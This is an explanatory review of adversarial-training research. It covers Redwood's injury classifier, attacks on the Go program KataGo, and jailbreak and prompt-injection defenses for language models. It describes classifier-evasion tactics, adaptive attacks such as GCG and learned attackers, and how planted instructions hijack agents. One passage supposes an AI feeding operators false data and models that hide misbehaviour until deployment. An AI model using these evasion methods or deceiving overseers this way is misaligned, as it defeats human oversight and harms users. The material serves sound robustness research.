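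The baseline and the final classifier gave different results on two snippets. The final classifier caught a reference to a dead character that the baseline missed. The baseline caught a remark that someone "didn't look so good" at an earlier meeting, which the final classifier missed. The researchers thought this remark probably implied an injury, though the man might have been drunk. Both classifiers missed a sentence that implied a death in a past life. Of all the misses, the researchers considered only the reference to the dead character a clear case of injury.

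Looser thresholds let more injuries through, which gives more failures to compare. The researchers tried thresholds up to 10% and still saw no meaningful difference between the classifiers, which makes a large effect on ordinary errors less likely, in either direction. However, Ziegler acknowledged to Filan that the test may have covered mainly one kind of violence, because the team had picked the generator's training stories in alphabetical order and so most of them were about the teenage spy Alex Rider.

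The miss count does not directly show how often the whole system produces an injury. After the opening of a fight scene, the generator may write 20 sentences before the classifier accepts one, and each is another chance for an injury to slip through. The quantity of interest is

$$F = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{P(\text{accepted and injurious} \mid x)}{P(\text{accepted} \mid x)}\right]$$

where $x$ is a story opening. To estimate it from the labeled snippets, the team gave more weight to openings whose continuations the classifier usually rejects. The result was 3.0 injuries per 100,000 continuations for the baseline and 2.2 for the final classifier. Both intervals start at zero and overlap almost entirely, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that they are probably too narrow.

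Without a filter, about 2,400 of every 100,000 continuations contained an injury. The baseline classifier, with its strict threshold, had already removed about 99.9 percent of injuries before adversarial training began. At the final classifier's estimated rate, about 22 of every million continuations would still contain an injury.

### Redwood's reassessment

In September 2022, Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the work had fallen well short of its aim and that Redwood's first announcement had given a misleading impression of success. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with Greenblatt published in 2026, Shlegeris said that the project had gone "surprisingly badly". He recalled that the techniques made the classifier somewhat more robust, but not hugely, and had little influence on later work of the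 same kind at the AI company Anthropic.

New failures were part of the reason for the reassessment. After the paper came out, Nate Thomas of Redwood spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a snippet that clearly describes an injury. A couple talk quietly about flowers and a garden, and then the man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, while calling out a list that includes patrol vehicles and nighttime spying. The classifier assigned a 0.10% probability of injury, well under its threshold.

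Astral Codex Ten reports several more failures from Redwood. Many open with a gentle or romantic scene, describe extreme violence in a few words, and then switch to another genre, such as search-engine spam. The classifier scored four of five such snippets with blatant injuries at 0.10% or less. The blogger guesses that the other genres gave the classifier too many alternatives to "violent scene".

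A follow-up analysis showed that the classifier had not properly learned its own adversarial examples. It put the probability of an injury below 50% on more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites held back from training, although contractors had labeled most such rewrites as injuries. At the strict threshold of 0.18%, it had rejected nearly all the injurious ones. Training must therefore have left most of their scores between 0.18% and 50%, high enough for rejection but too low to count as probable injuries.

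Ziegler offered several explanations. One was that the classifier was too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. Another was the choice of examples. The team had told contractors to drive the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way to do that was to make the injury barely recognizable. In a typical example, one character teases another for struggling to cut someone's throat, and the second replies that her companion made it look easy the day before, which only hints at an earlier victim. Training on such hints was unlikely to fix the failure with the exploding eyes.

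The contractors also tended to repeat themselves. Surge AI, a firm that supplied many of them, describes two favorite tactics. One was to say that something must happen to prevent an injury, and then that it didn't happen. For example, Jackie has to press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and the timer runs out. The other was to describe injuries poetically, with "wine-colored wetness" in place of blood. The team updated the classifier only once during the tool-assisted round, so contractors could keep using a tactic long after it had stopped yielding useful training data. Ziegler thought that many small batches, with retraining after each, would have forced them to explore more widely.

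He thought mistakes in execution could explain the failures, so he did not consider the project a clean negative result. He took it as evidence that robustness is hard to achieve in a difficult setting, and as weak evidence about what a better-run project could achieve on an easier task. That is a reasonable reading of a single experiment, but his explanations remain untested. Correcting the main problems would have meant starting nearly from scratch, and the team turned to simpler tasks whose failures a program could check.

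### Learning to spot the attack

Ziegler also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize how the attacks were written. After twenty minutes of word substitutions, a snippet often reads strangely. A classifier can lower its training loss by treating strange wording as evidence of injury, without getting better at telling whether someone has been hurt. Attackers who keep using the same style will then need longer to succeed, but attacks in a different style and injuries described in ordinary prose will be as likely to get through as before.

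The classifier could have learned this shortcut from its training data, where about 62 percent of the tool-assisted rewrites described an injury, compared with 10 percent of the original snippets. Thomas's success with an unfamiliar kind of snippet also fits this explanation. The low scores on held-out rewrites fit it less well, because a classifier that fully detected the style should have scored them at around 60 percent, and this one almost never went above 50 percent. It may have detected the style only weakly, but with a threshold of 0.18 percent, even a low estimated probability of injury is enough to reject a sentence.

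The rise from 20 to 44 minutes without the tool leaves open whether training helped against unfamiliar kinds of attack. The attacks made without the tool contained none of its substitutions, but the classifier had already trained on contractors' hand-written attacks. A clearer test would have used attackers with different habits, or snippets that readers could not tell apart from ordinary fan fiction.

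More rounds of training might have removed the shortcut. Once the classifier rejects everything that looks like an attack, only attacks that look like normal text can succeed, and training on those should teach it about injuries. But Ziegler expected the same problem to persist up to far more powerful AI systems. If the attacks are too weak to fool a model, it may learn to defend against those attacks alone without becoming robust.

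### Would step-by-step reasoning have helped?

In a reply to the reassessment, Quintin Pope reported trying the snippet with the exploding eyes on GPT-3. GPT-3 answered incorrectly when he asked directly whether the text contained violence or injury, but it identified the injury when his prompt led it through the text one sentence at a time. He had adjusted the prompt's wording because the more usual "let's think step by step" often produced confused reasoning.

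Thomas answered that this was unsurprising, because he had built the snippet to fool Redwood's classifier, not GPT-3. He thought the important question was how easily someone could find a failure by attacking the new model with the same tools. Pope pointed out that the snippet had also fooled GPT-3 until the model reasoned through the text, so the reasoning had made a difference. He agreed that it was worth finding out how hard a reasoning classifier would be to attack.

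Both points are correct, but Thomas's is more relevant to robustness. The snippet was a static attack on GPT-3, and image defenses often survived static attacks before failing against adaptive ones. Pope's result shows that reasoning can correct one particular error, but not how long an attacker would need to find another.

Answering the question would have required changes to Redwood's tool, which relied on a score that changed slightly with each word, whereas GPT-3's written verdict was a plain yes or no. Pope suggested sampling several chains of reasoning and rejecting a sentence if enough of them ended in a verdict of injury. Sam Marks, another commenter, proposed training a classifier on the story together with the model's reasoning, which would restore a continuous score and a gradient. Neither reported running such an attack.

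### Failures of understanding and failures that require competence

A classifier that passes the snippet about Jackie and the timer may have failed to work out what happens to her legs. Ziegler called this a capability failure, since even a model that was "trying its best" could make this mistake. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes, but researchers would learn little from that about whether a model has the intended goals.

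The team had seen the difficulty from the start. In 2021, Shlegeris did not count a miss as a failure if the generator had not understood the injury either. He tested this by having language models continue the story and checking whether the character was hurt. In one snippet, priests aim deadly spells at a character named Fil, and the continuation says only that a few succeeded. Smaller models continued the story as though Fil were fine, so Shlegeris did not count the miss. He admitted that he did not know how often a model's continuations had to mention the harm for the model to count as having understood it. The published results instead count every miss.

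Ziegler contrasted these errors with catastrophes that require skill. His example was an AI system that hacks into the data center where it runs and feeds the operators false data so that everything looks normal. Misunderstanding a sentence would not lead a system to do this. A system capable of it should also be capable of refraining. Ziegler saw this as a central reason for optimism, because avoiding the catastrophe should then be easy given the right incentives.

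Ziegler suggested bringing the injury task closer to this case by counting only vividly described injuries and training the generator itself instead of a separate filter. A very weak generator would almost never produce a vivid injury by accident. A generator that did produce them would have to know something about how such descriptions work, and it could in principle use that knowledge to avoid them. He did not claim to know that training would teach it to do so.

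Even a system that could easily avoid failures has to be trained to avoid them, and a model with its own aims might not reveal its failures in training. In the interview with Filan, Ziegler described two ways such a model might wait, and linked each to one of the project's two main measurements. The model could behave well until it saw a clear sign that training was over. A search for unusual inputs is meant to expose this behavior. Or, if the model could not tell training from use, it could misbehave at random, so rarely that it would probably never do so in training but probably would at some point in use. A low random failure rate is meant to limit that danger.

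Filan raised a third possibility, that the model steers the world into a situation that has never come up before and misbehaves only there. Ziegler replied that the steering would already be unacceptable behavior, and that the people overseeing the model would have to catch it then. The injury classifier could not be used to test any of these possibilities directly, because it had no goal to hide.

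## Go programs trained against the strategies that beat them

Ziegler attributed many of the injury classifier's misses to limited understanding. Programs that play the board game Go are a good test of how far ability alone helps, because the best of them are far stronger than any human player. They are also easier to test than a text filter. An attacker can only make legal moves, and the rules determine who won, so nobody has to judge whether a failure is real.

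In late 2022, researchers announced that they had trained a program to beat the strongest publicly available Go program, although amateurs could easily beat the new program. The strong program's developer and a team of outside researchers have since tried to remove the weakness it exploited through further training.

### Capturing a ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A stone's liberties are the empty points directly next to it, and connected stones of one color form a group and share their liberties. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Playing well depends largely on judging which groups are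 safe and, when two groups surround each other, which will run out of liberties first.

The cyclic attack exploits a mistake in that judgment. The attacker places a small group in an area that the other program, the victim, controls. The victim surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones form a ring. The attacker then loosely surrounds the ring from outside and starts filling its liberties. The victim could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, which have few liberties, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The ring is so large that losing it normally loses the game.

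Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used this attack against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and its search uses the network to look ahead through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

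At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the attacker won 97% of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move even on high-end home hardware, KataGo still lost 36 games out of 50. The attacker used only 600 visits. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

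The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness instead of playing better Go. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

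Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs, so it would be expected to win almost none of these games.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, already knew that Go programs had trouble with ring-shaped groups. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he recalled testing several other programs when the weakness was first found, in 2020 or 2021. But as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it before them. In a discussion under the 2023 essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimated that large rings of the kind that cause trouble arise in fewer than 0.1% of games. The flaw therefore rarely affected KataGo until an opponent set out to build rings on purpose.

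### An attacker trained on a frozen victim

KataGo learned Go by self-play, in which a program plays huge numbers of games against itself and learns from the results. Wang and colleagues adapted this process to train their attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from the games. They trained the attacker only on its own moves, because training on KataGo's moves too would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

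They also changed the attacker's search so that it predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's network. In self-play, a program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense because the opponent is a copy of itself. For this change, the researchers needed to be able to run KataGo's network on any position they liked, but they did not need to see its parameters.

An untrained attacker would have lost nearly every game to full-strength KataGo, so the researchers started it against an early, weak version and moved it on to a later one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Once it could beat the latest version playing without search, they gradually gave that version more search visits.

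The first attack this process produced made KataGo pass too early, ending the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It worked only when KataGo did little or no search. Training the attacker took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100 GPU. The researchers blocked the attack with a hand-written rule about passing, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

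The researchers repeated the training against the patched program, which produced the cyclic attack. Training the second attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, about a hundred times as many as the first, but it could beat KataGo even when KataGo searched enough to play far above human level. The patch had made the next flaw harder to find but no less serious.

### KataGo's own defensive training

In December 2022, Wu added adversarial training to KataGo's regular training by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as online players found new examples. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits, although it had once beaten KataGo at much higher visit counts. By the rule of three, its true win rate at 32 visits was probably below 6%.

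Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker against the defended networks for another 1,155 GPU-days. The attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings, though in a slightly different way. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, continued this work with later versions of KataGo.

| KataGo network | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of KataGo's |
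|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | First retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Second retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Second retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Third retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Third retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

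The compute shares are estimates by Tseng and colleagues and include the compute used to train any earlier attacker that the researchers started from. Wang and colleagues had estimated the original attacker's share at 14%.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the two attackers that had beaten the December network to the training data. When the same attackers played the May 2024 network, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits.

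Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 attacker further against the May 2024 network. After 293 GPU-days, about 0.7% of the compute that had gone into KataGo by then, it was winning 56% of games at 65,536 visits, with a larger and more oblong ring than before. The researchers stopped while the win rate was still rising, because games against a deeply searching victim had come to require a lot of compute. More training would probably have raised the win rate further.

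The gift attack exploits one of Go's rules instead of using rings. Go forbids moves that would recreate an earlier board position, so that games cannot go on forever. The attacker builds a position in which KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. The rule forbids the recapture, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo's network receives the forbidden moves as input, and giving up the stones would not help it even without the rule.

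Wu explained the mistake in a reply to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project. The same shape appears fairly often in normal games, where a different order of moves makes it harmless. The exact repetition rule doesn't matter in more than 99.9% of positions, and the network's estimates for these positions did not change when Wu changed the rule. Wu thought the network had most likely overgeneralized from the harmless cases. Searching just two or three moves ahead reveals the mistake, so extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring.

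### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Wu devoted only a small share of KataGo's training to attack positions because he also wanted to preserve its strength in normal games. Tseng and colleagues trained more heavily against attacks. Starting from the undefended 2022 network, they trained a victim against the original attacker, trained the attacker against the new victim, and repeated the cycle for nine rounds. The victim played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.

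Each victim quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of its games against the attacker it was training against, and it also beat the attackers from earlier rounds. But the victims rarely reached 100 percent. In the first round, the win rate leveled off after 14 GPU-days, and the researchers continued training to 61 GPU-days in the hope of a perfect record. In the ninth round, the win rate stayed at around 97 percent throughout, even though the attacker was a known opponent with a weak strategy.

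New attackers did much better. The last one in the series won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training used about a quarter as much compute as the victim's.

The researchers also trained two attackers outside the series. They started the first from a version of the original attacker saved before it had learned to capture rings, hoping it would find a different strategy, but it learned to capture rings anyway. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the victim's compute, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The second started from the finished original attacker and won 91% at 512 visits, but it also failed when the victim searched more deeply.

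In rounds five, six and eight, the attackers performed poorly against victims with 16 or more visits, which could have made the defense look effective. But the ninth attacker, which trained for longer, also beat the victims from those rounds, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck. Weak attacks had made many image defenses look strong in the same way.

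The repeated training also seems to have made the program somewhat weaker overall. The undefended 2022 network beat the final victim in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Go does not require this trade-off in principle, because a perfect player would be strong against every opponent. The researchers had simplified KataGo's training settings for these runs, which may explain part of the decline.

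### A vision transformer

KataGo and probably the other programs vulnerable to the attack use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighboring points on the board. To test whether this design caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, in which a single layer can combine information from across the whole board.

The new program, a transformer, trained by self-play for 563 GPU-days. The researchers estimate that it played at the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic attacker had never played against a transformer, but it still won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged rings even on boards as small as 11 by 11.

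The extra training for this attack took 409 GPU-days, about 73 percent of the compute used to train the victim. Including its earlier training, the attacker used more than four times as much compute as the victim. The experiment shows that a program without a convolutional network can have the same weakness, but not how much compute it would take to attack a transformer trained for as long as KataGo.

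### Cost and search after defensive training

Defensive training made old attacks nearly useless and, according to Tseng and colleagues, raised the compute needed for new ones. For the nine-round victim, that increase came at higher search levels. At 256 visits, a new attacker was beating it in more than 60 percent of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended network. Raising the victim's search from 256 to 1,024 visits slightly more than quadrupled the compute needed to train an attacker to beat it, and the attacker made little headway at search levels above that. The original attacker, by contrast, had quickly learned to beat the undefended network at high search levels once it could win at low ones.

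More search helped against every attacker. It stopped the two that trained outside the nine-round series, but was much less effective against the strongest cyclic attackers. Tseng and colleagues found that a victim had to add more search to beat those attackers than to beat a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed.

Wang and colleagues had thought that much more adversarial training might eventually make KataGo require too much compute to exploit. The compute used to retrain the attacker does not show this happening by May 2024. The first retraining took 1,155 GPU-days and produced a 47% win rate at 4,096 visits. The second took 1,098 and reached 65%, and the third took 293 and reached 75%. The second and third runs started from the same attacker, and the third faced a network with more defensive training. But the two runs are not cleanly comparable, since Tseng and colleagues attribute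 the slow second run to an overly gradual training schedule and an attack that happened to be hard to improve.

They also proposed a standard that does not depend on compute, calling a program human-robust if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably do much better. None of the defended programs met this standard. Amateurs can answer the attacks correctly almost every time, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring.

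### Why rings are hard to learn

In Wu's explanation, a convolutional network can count the liberties of a long chain of stones by passing a running total from each point to its neighbor. If the stones to the east have three liberties and this point adds one, it passes four to the west. This works for chains that branch, because each liberty reaches the total by only one route. In a ring, the total can travel around and include the same liberties again, so the group appears much safer than it is.

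Some evidence supports this. When Wu edited positions to break the ring but left the other important features in place, the misjudgment consistently disappeared. The essay's author doubted that miscounted liberties fully explained the failure, since KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has internal liberties. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring, so the theory predicts KataGo will solve them. He was more than 70 percent confident in the general idea that a local counting method and a shortage of examples together cause the problem. A method that also handled rings would be harder to learn and would rarely matter in training. Like a proxy goal, the faulty method gives the right answer in nearly every training game.

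The vision transformer weakens the part of the theory about the network's design, because its layers can compare distant points directly and it still misjudged rings. The design may still contribute. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a hybrid with some transformer layers on a million games between strong human players. They tested both on 24 recorded games of the cyclic attacker and put the probability of a successful attack at 70% for the convolutional network and 24% for the hybrid. The attack was static, so the result does not show how the hybrid would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

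With convolution ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues considered self-play a likely candidate. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so if it misjudges a ring as safe, the ring is unlikely to be attacked and the mistake goes unpunished. But the convolutional network of Ju and colleagues learned from human games and had the same weakness. Large rings are rare in those games too, which suggests that the shortage of examples matters more than self-play itself. Wu's defensive training also fits this explanation, since the network's judgments of many ring positions changed dramatically within two months after he added such positions to a few tenths of a percent of games.

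The nine-round experiment may have suffered from a similar lack of variety. Each attacker started from the previous one, and all nine used rings. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the victim to resist them, which limited how many the researchers could collect. They suggest two remedies, neither of which they tested. One is to look for ways to generate attacks with less compute, including the relaxed adversarial training that Christiano and Hubinger had proposed. The other is to train a program against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself.

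### A few flaws or an open-ended supply?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives two interpretations of the original attack. KataGo might have learned the basic concepts of Go and have only one or two bugs, which some adversarial training could fix. Or it might have so many flaws that someone could always train another attacker to find a new one. The author considered the second possibility much more worrying.

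The later experiments give some support to the first reading. Nearly all the attacks that worked at high search levels involved rings. Training stopped the attacks it targeted, including the gift attack. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully.

Wu's reply to *Beyond the Board* explains why such a collection might have to be very large. Rings differ in size, in the spaces they enclose, in whether the stones inside are alive, in how many liberties each group has, and in whether they contain another ring. Each difference can change the correct move, and ten independent yes-or-no features would give 1,024 kinds of position. Wu expects any one attacker to find one or two kinds that work and exploit those, leaving the others undiscovered.

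The two readings are easier to reconcile if we count causes separately from failures. Most of the attacks may work because the network has no general method for judging rings. That one flaw can produce an enormous number of losing positions, and training on some of them has not taught the network a general method. Amateurs can use the same simple defense against all these variations, which suggests that the concept is not especially difficult. But fixing how the network handles rings would not have prevented the gift attack or the early-passing trick, so there were at least a few separate flaws.

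A similar shift of weakness appeared in a much smaller system. Quantum computers make errors constantly, and a program called a decoder uses measurements to infer whether an error has corrupted the stored information. Ikeda (2025), in *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an attacker to flip measurement bits until a neural-network decoder reported an error where there was none. The attacker succeeded on 91.2% of test cases, usually by flipping a single bit, and most often the same one.

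After adversarial training, the original attacker succeeded on 16.2% of cases. The decoder's ordinary accuracy fell from about 96% to 94.5%. Ikeda then trained a new attacker from scratch, and a different bit accounted for most of its successful attacks. The weakness had moved, but the paper gives no overall success rate for the new attacker, so how much the weakness shrank is unknown.

The decoder is also far simpler than a Go program. Its input has only eight bits, so Ikeda could have tested all 256 possible inputs without training an attacker. With so few bits, flipping one may also produce a pattern for which "no error" is no longer the best answer. Some of the apparent failures could then be reasonable responses, as with some of the altered CIFAR-10 images.

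### KataGo's newer networks

KataGo has changed considerably since these tests. A larger series of networks appeared in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues did not test it because that would have required extra engineering work. KataGo's training page lists an even larger network that joined the self-play training in April 2026. KataGo also released transformer-based networks in 2026. AI Sensei, a Go-analysis service, adopted the strongest of them and reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights (*Transformers are here*).

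Fewer misreadings in ordinary games would not show that the ring weakness is gone, because the earlier networks rarely encountered it in ordinary games either. Tseng and colleagues found the weakness in their vision transformer, but it had far less training than KataGo, and they did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it. The 56% win rate at 65,536 visits is for the May 2024 network, and nobody appears to have published a test of the 2026 networks against an attacker trained to beat them.

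## Language models trained on jailbreaks and prompt injections

Unlike a Go program, a language model accepts any input, and someone has to read its answer to tell whether it has failed. Attackers exploit the unrestricted input in two main ways. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for an innocent user. A model that follows these instructions might send the user's private messages to a stranger.

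Researchers have trained models against jailbreaks and prompt injections and then attacked them again. In 2025, adaptive attacks broke well-known defenses of this kind. A few newer defenses are much more resistant, though none stops every attack.

### Why text is harder than images

Gradient attacks on images rely on tiny changes to pixel values, but text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) with nothing halfway between them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that small changes in wording can also shift a model's behavior greatly and unpredictably. The best-known gradient attack on language models, GCG, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then tests them on the model. A standard run makes about 256,000 queries to find one string of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and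 generally prefer to have another language model rewrite whole passages.

The range of possible attacks is also open-ended, because people can phrase the same request in endlessly many ways and text has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) describes another difficulty, which concerns the model's output. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and if it always opens with a refusal, it looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests. Training can then fail to address what the model does once an attacker gets it past the opening.

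Automated tests can miscount failures. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked by hand how a benchmark's official test, which looks for a telltale word, had scored 1,024 answers. The test had wrongly counted 67 of them as successful attacks, often because the word appeared inside a longer one. The team instead had three language models each judge every answer three times, and counted an attack as successful only if all nine verdicts agreed. This method made no mistakes on the same sample.

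### What three defenses train a model to do

Circuit Breakers is a defense against jailbreaks. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, presented it as an alternative to adversarial training, because it works from harmful answers instead of the attacks that produce them. As a model writes, its inner layers compute long lists of numbers, called representations, that encode the text. On harmful text, training pushes the representations away from those of the original model, using the loss

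$$L_{\text{harm}} = \max\big(0, \cos(r_0, r)\big)$$

where $r_0$ is the original model's representation and $r$ the new one. The loss reaches zero when the two are at right angles, and by then the model should no longer be able to continue the harmful answer. A second term penalizes changes on harmless conversations.

A Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters complied with an average of 3.8% of harmful requests across nine attacks and a test with no attack, down from 38.1%. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported 100% success with an attack that alters the numbers representing the input rather than the words themselves. People who can only type text cannot do this, and Schwinn cautioned that the result might not carry over to more realistic attacks.

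StruQ and Meta-SecAlign are defenses against prompt injection. StruQ puts untrusted material in a separate message type and trains the model to follow only the instructions outside it. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) keeps this separation and trains the model on pairs of answers. Each pair responds to an ordinary request accompanied by data in which an unrelated instruction has been planted. The preferred answer follows the user's request, and the rejected answer follows the planted instruction. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The planted instructions follow a few simple patterns fixed in advance, so they don't adapt to the model during training.

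Static attacks on the 70-billion-parameter version succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7%, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles simulated banking, travel and office tasks. On a different benchmark, GCG attacks adapted to the model still succeeded 47.1% of the time, down from 98.1%.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses. Three were the trained defenses just described. Three others added instructions to the prompt, four used a separate filter, and two relied on information that the attacker supposedly lacked.

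The team chose attackers to suit each defense. One attacker was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which had 32 sessions of five attempts on each case. Another was a search program that kept a pool of candidate attacks and used a language model to improve them, with up to 800 queries per case. The team also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, which drew over 500 people.

Most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The learning attacker had a 100% success rate against both Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 2% for static AgentDojo attacks.

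Meta-SecAlign's training made attacks somewhat harder to find. The median successful search took 37 queries, compared with 14 against the same model without the training. The number of queries less than tripled, even though the defense looked almost perfect on the static test. Static tests of this kind are easy to pass. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks to zero with a simple filter and no retraining.

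People and the search program both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defense. The people together succeeded on all 29, and the program succeeded on 69%. The comparison favors the people, because the program ran once on each case while many contestants could try it. Three people attempted every case; the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. Still, a defense that withstands automated search may fail when many people attack it.

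### Is a fixed collection of attacks to blame?

Nasr and colleagues argue from experience with image classifiers that a model trained on a fixed collection of attacks learns to resist little beyond those attacks. In their view, training makes a model robust only when it includes an attacker that keeps producing new attacks on the current version of the model. This explanation fits Circuit Breakers less well than the other two, since its training data consist mainly of harmful answers.

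*Semantic Overlays* (2026) trained a prompt-injection defense on a stored bank of GCG attacks. The defense learned to block those attacks, and attacks found in one round rarely worked in the next, but the success rate of new attacks never fell below 28% and later rose again. GCG took minutes per attack, which was too slow to run during training, so the researchers replaced it there with an attacker that makes continuous adjustments instead of choosing tokens. The AI model Claude Fable 5.1 had proposed this approach. The defense trained this way blocked GCG on most test items.

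The *SecPO* experiments tested the idea on a larger scale. For each training example, Chen and colleagues had a language model propose eight attacks on the current version of the model, kept the best, and repeated this 30 times, for 240 attempts. They also changed the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[R(y^+)-R(y^-)]\big), \qquad R(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y\mid x_{\text{clean}})}$$

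Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_0$ those of the original, undefended model. The preferred answer is $y^+$, the rejected one is $y^-$, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. Meta-SecAlign uses the same loss, except that it has the injected input $x_{\text{inj}}$ in the denominator of $R$ as well as the numerator, so it keeps the trained model close to an undefended model's behavior under attack. SecPO has the clean input in the denominator, so it compares the trained model with the original model's behavior without an attack.

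Three kinds of adaptive attack succeeded 85% to 95% of the time against a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained with Meta-SecAlign. They succeeded 7% to 12% of the time against the same model trained with SecPO, although SecPO's training included none of the three. Generating attacks during training cut success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the attack, and SecPO's new loss function cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. SecPO's training took 18 hours on 16 high-end chips, plus calls to commercial models that wrote and judged the attacks.

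So far, the results support the explanation. But Chen and colleagues also saved the attacks from this run and used them to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The training still worked, even though the collection of attacks was fixed and had been made to fool a different model. When the team repeated Nasr and colleagues' search attack on AgentDojo, with up to 800 attempts per case, it succeeded 8.8% of the time.

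Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, went further and trained the same Qwen model only on simple planted instructions, much like Meta-SecAlign's. What they changed was the feedback. The model answers an input that contains an injection, and the original model, given the same input without the injection, scores every token of the answer:

$$A_t = \log \pi_0(z_t \mid x_{\text{clean}}, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x_{\text{inj}}, z_{<t})$$

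Training encourages a token $z_t$ when this score is positive and discourages it when negative. If the model does the user's task and then also obeys the attacker, training penalizes only the second part of the answer. Meta-SecAlign's training instead treats each answer as a whole, as does GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that Peng and colleagues used for comparison.

The table gives success rates against Qwen3.6-27B. The learning attacker, PISmith, trains separately against each model and then gets ten attempts per case.

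| Defense | Attacks in training | PISmith, 10 attempts | Search on AgentDojo, 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 98% | 81.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign | simple, fixed | 94.0% | 78.8% |
| GRPO | simple, fixed | 61.2% | – |
| SecOPD | simple, fixed | 9.0% | – |
| SecPO | optimized on another model, then fixed | 1.8% | 8.8% |

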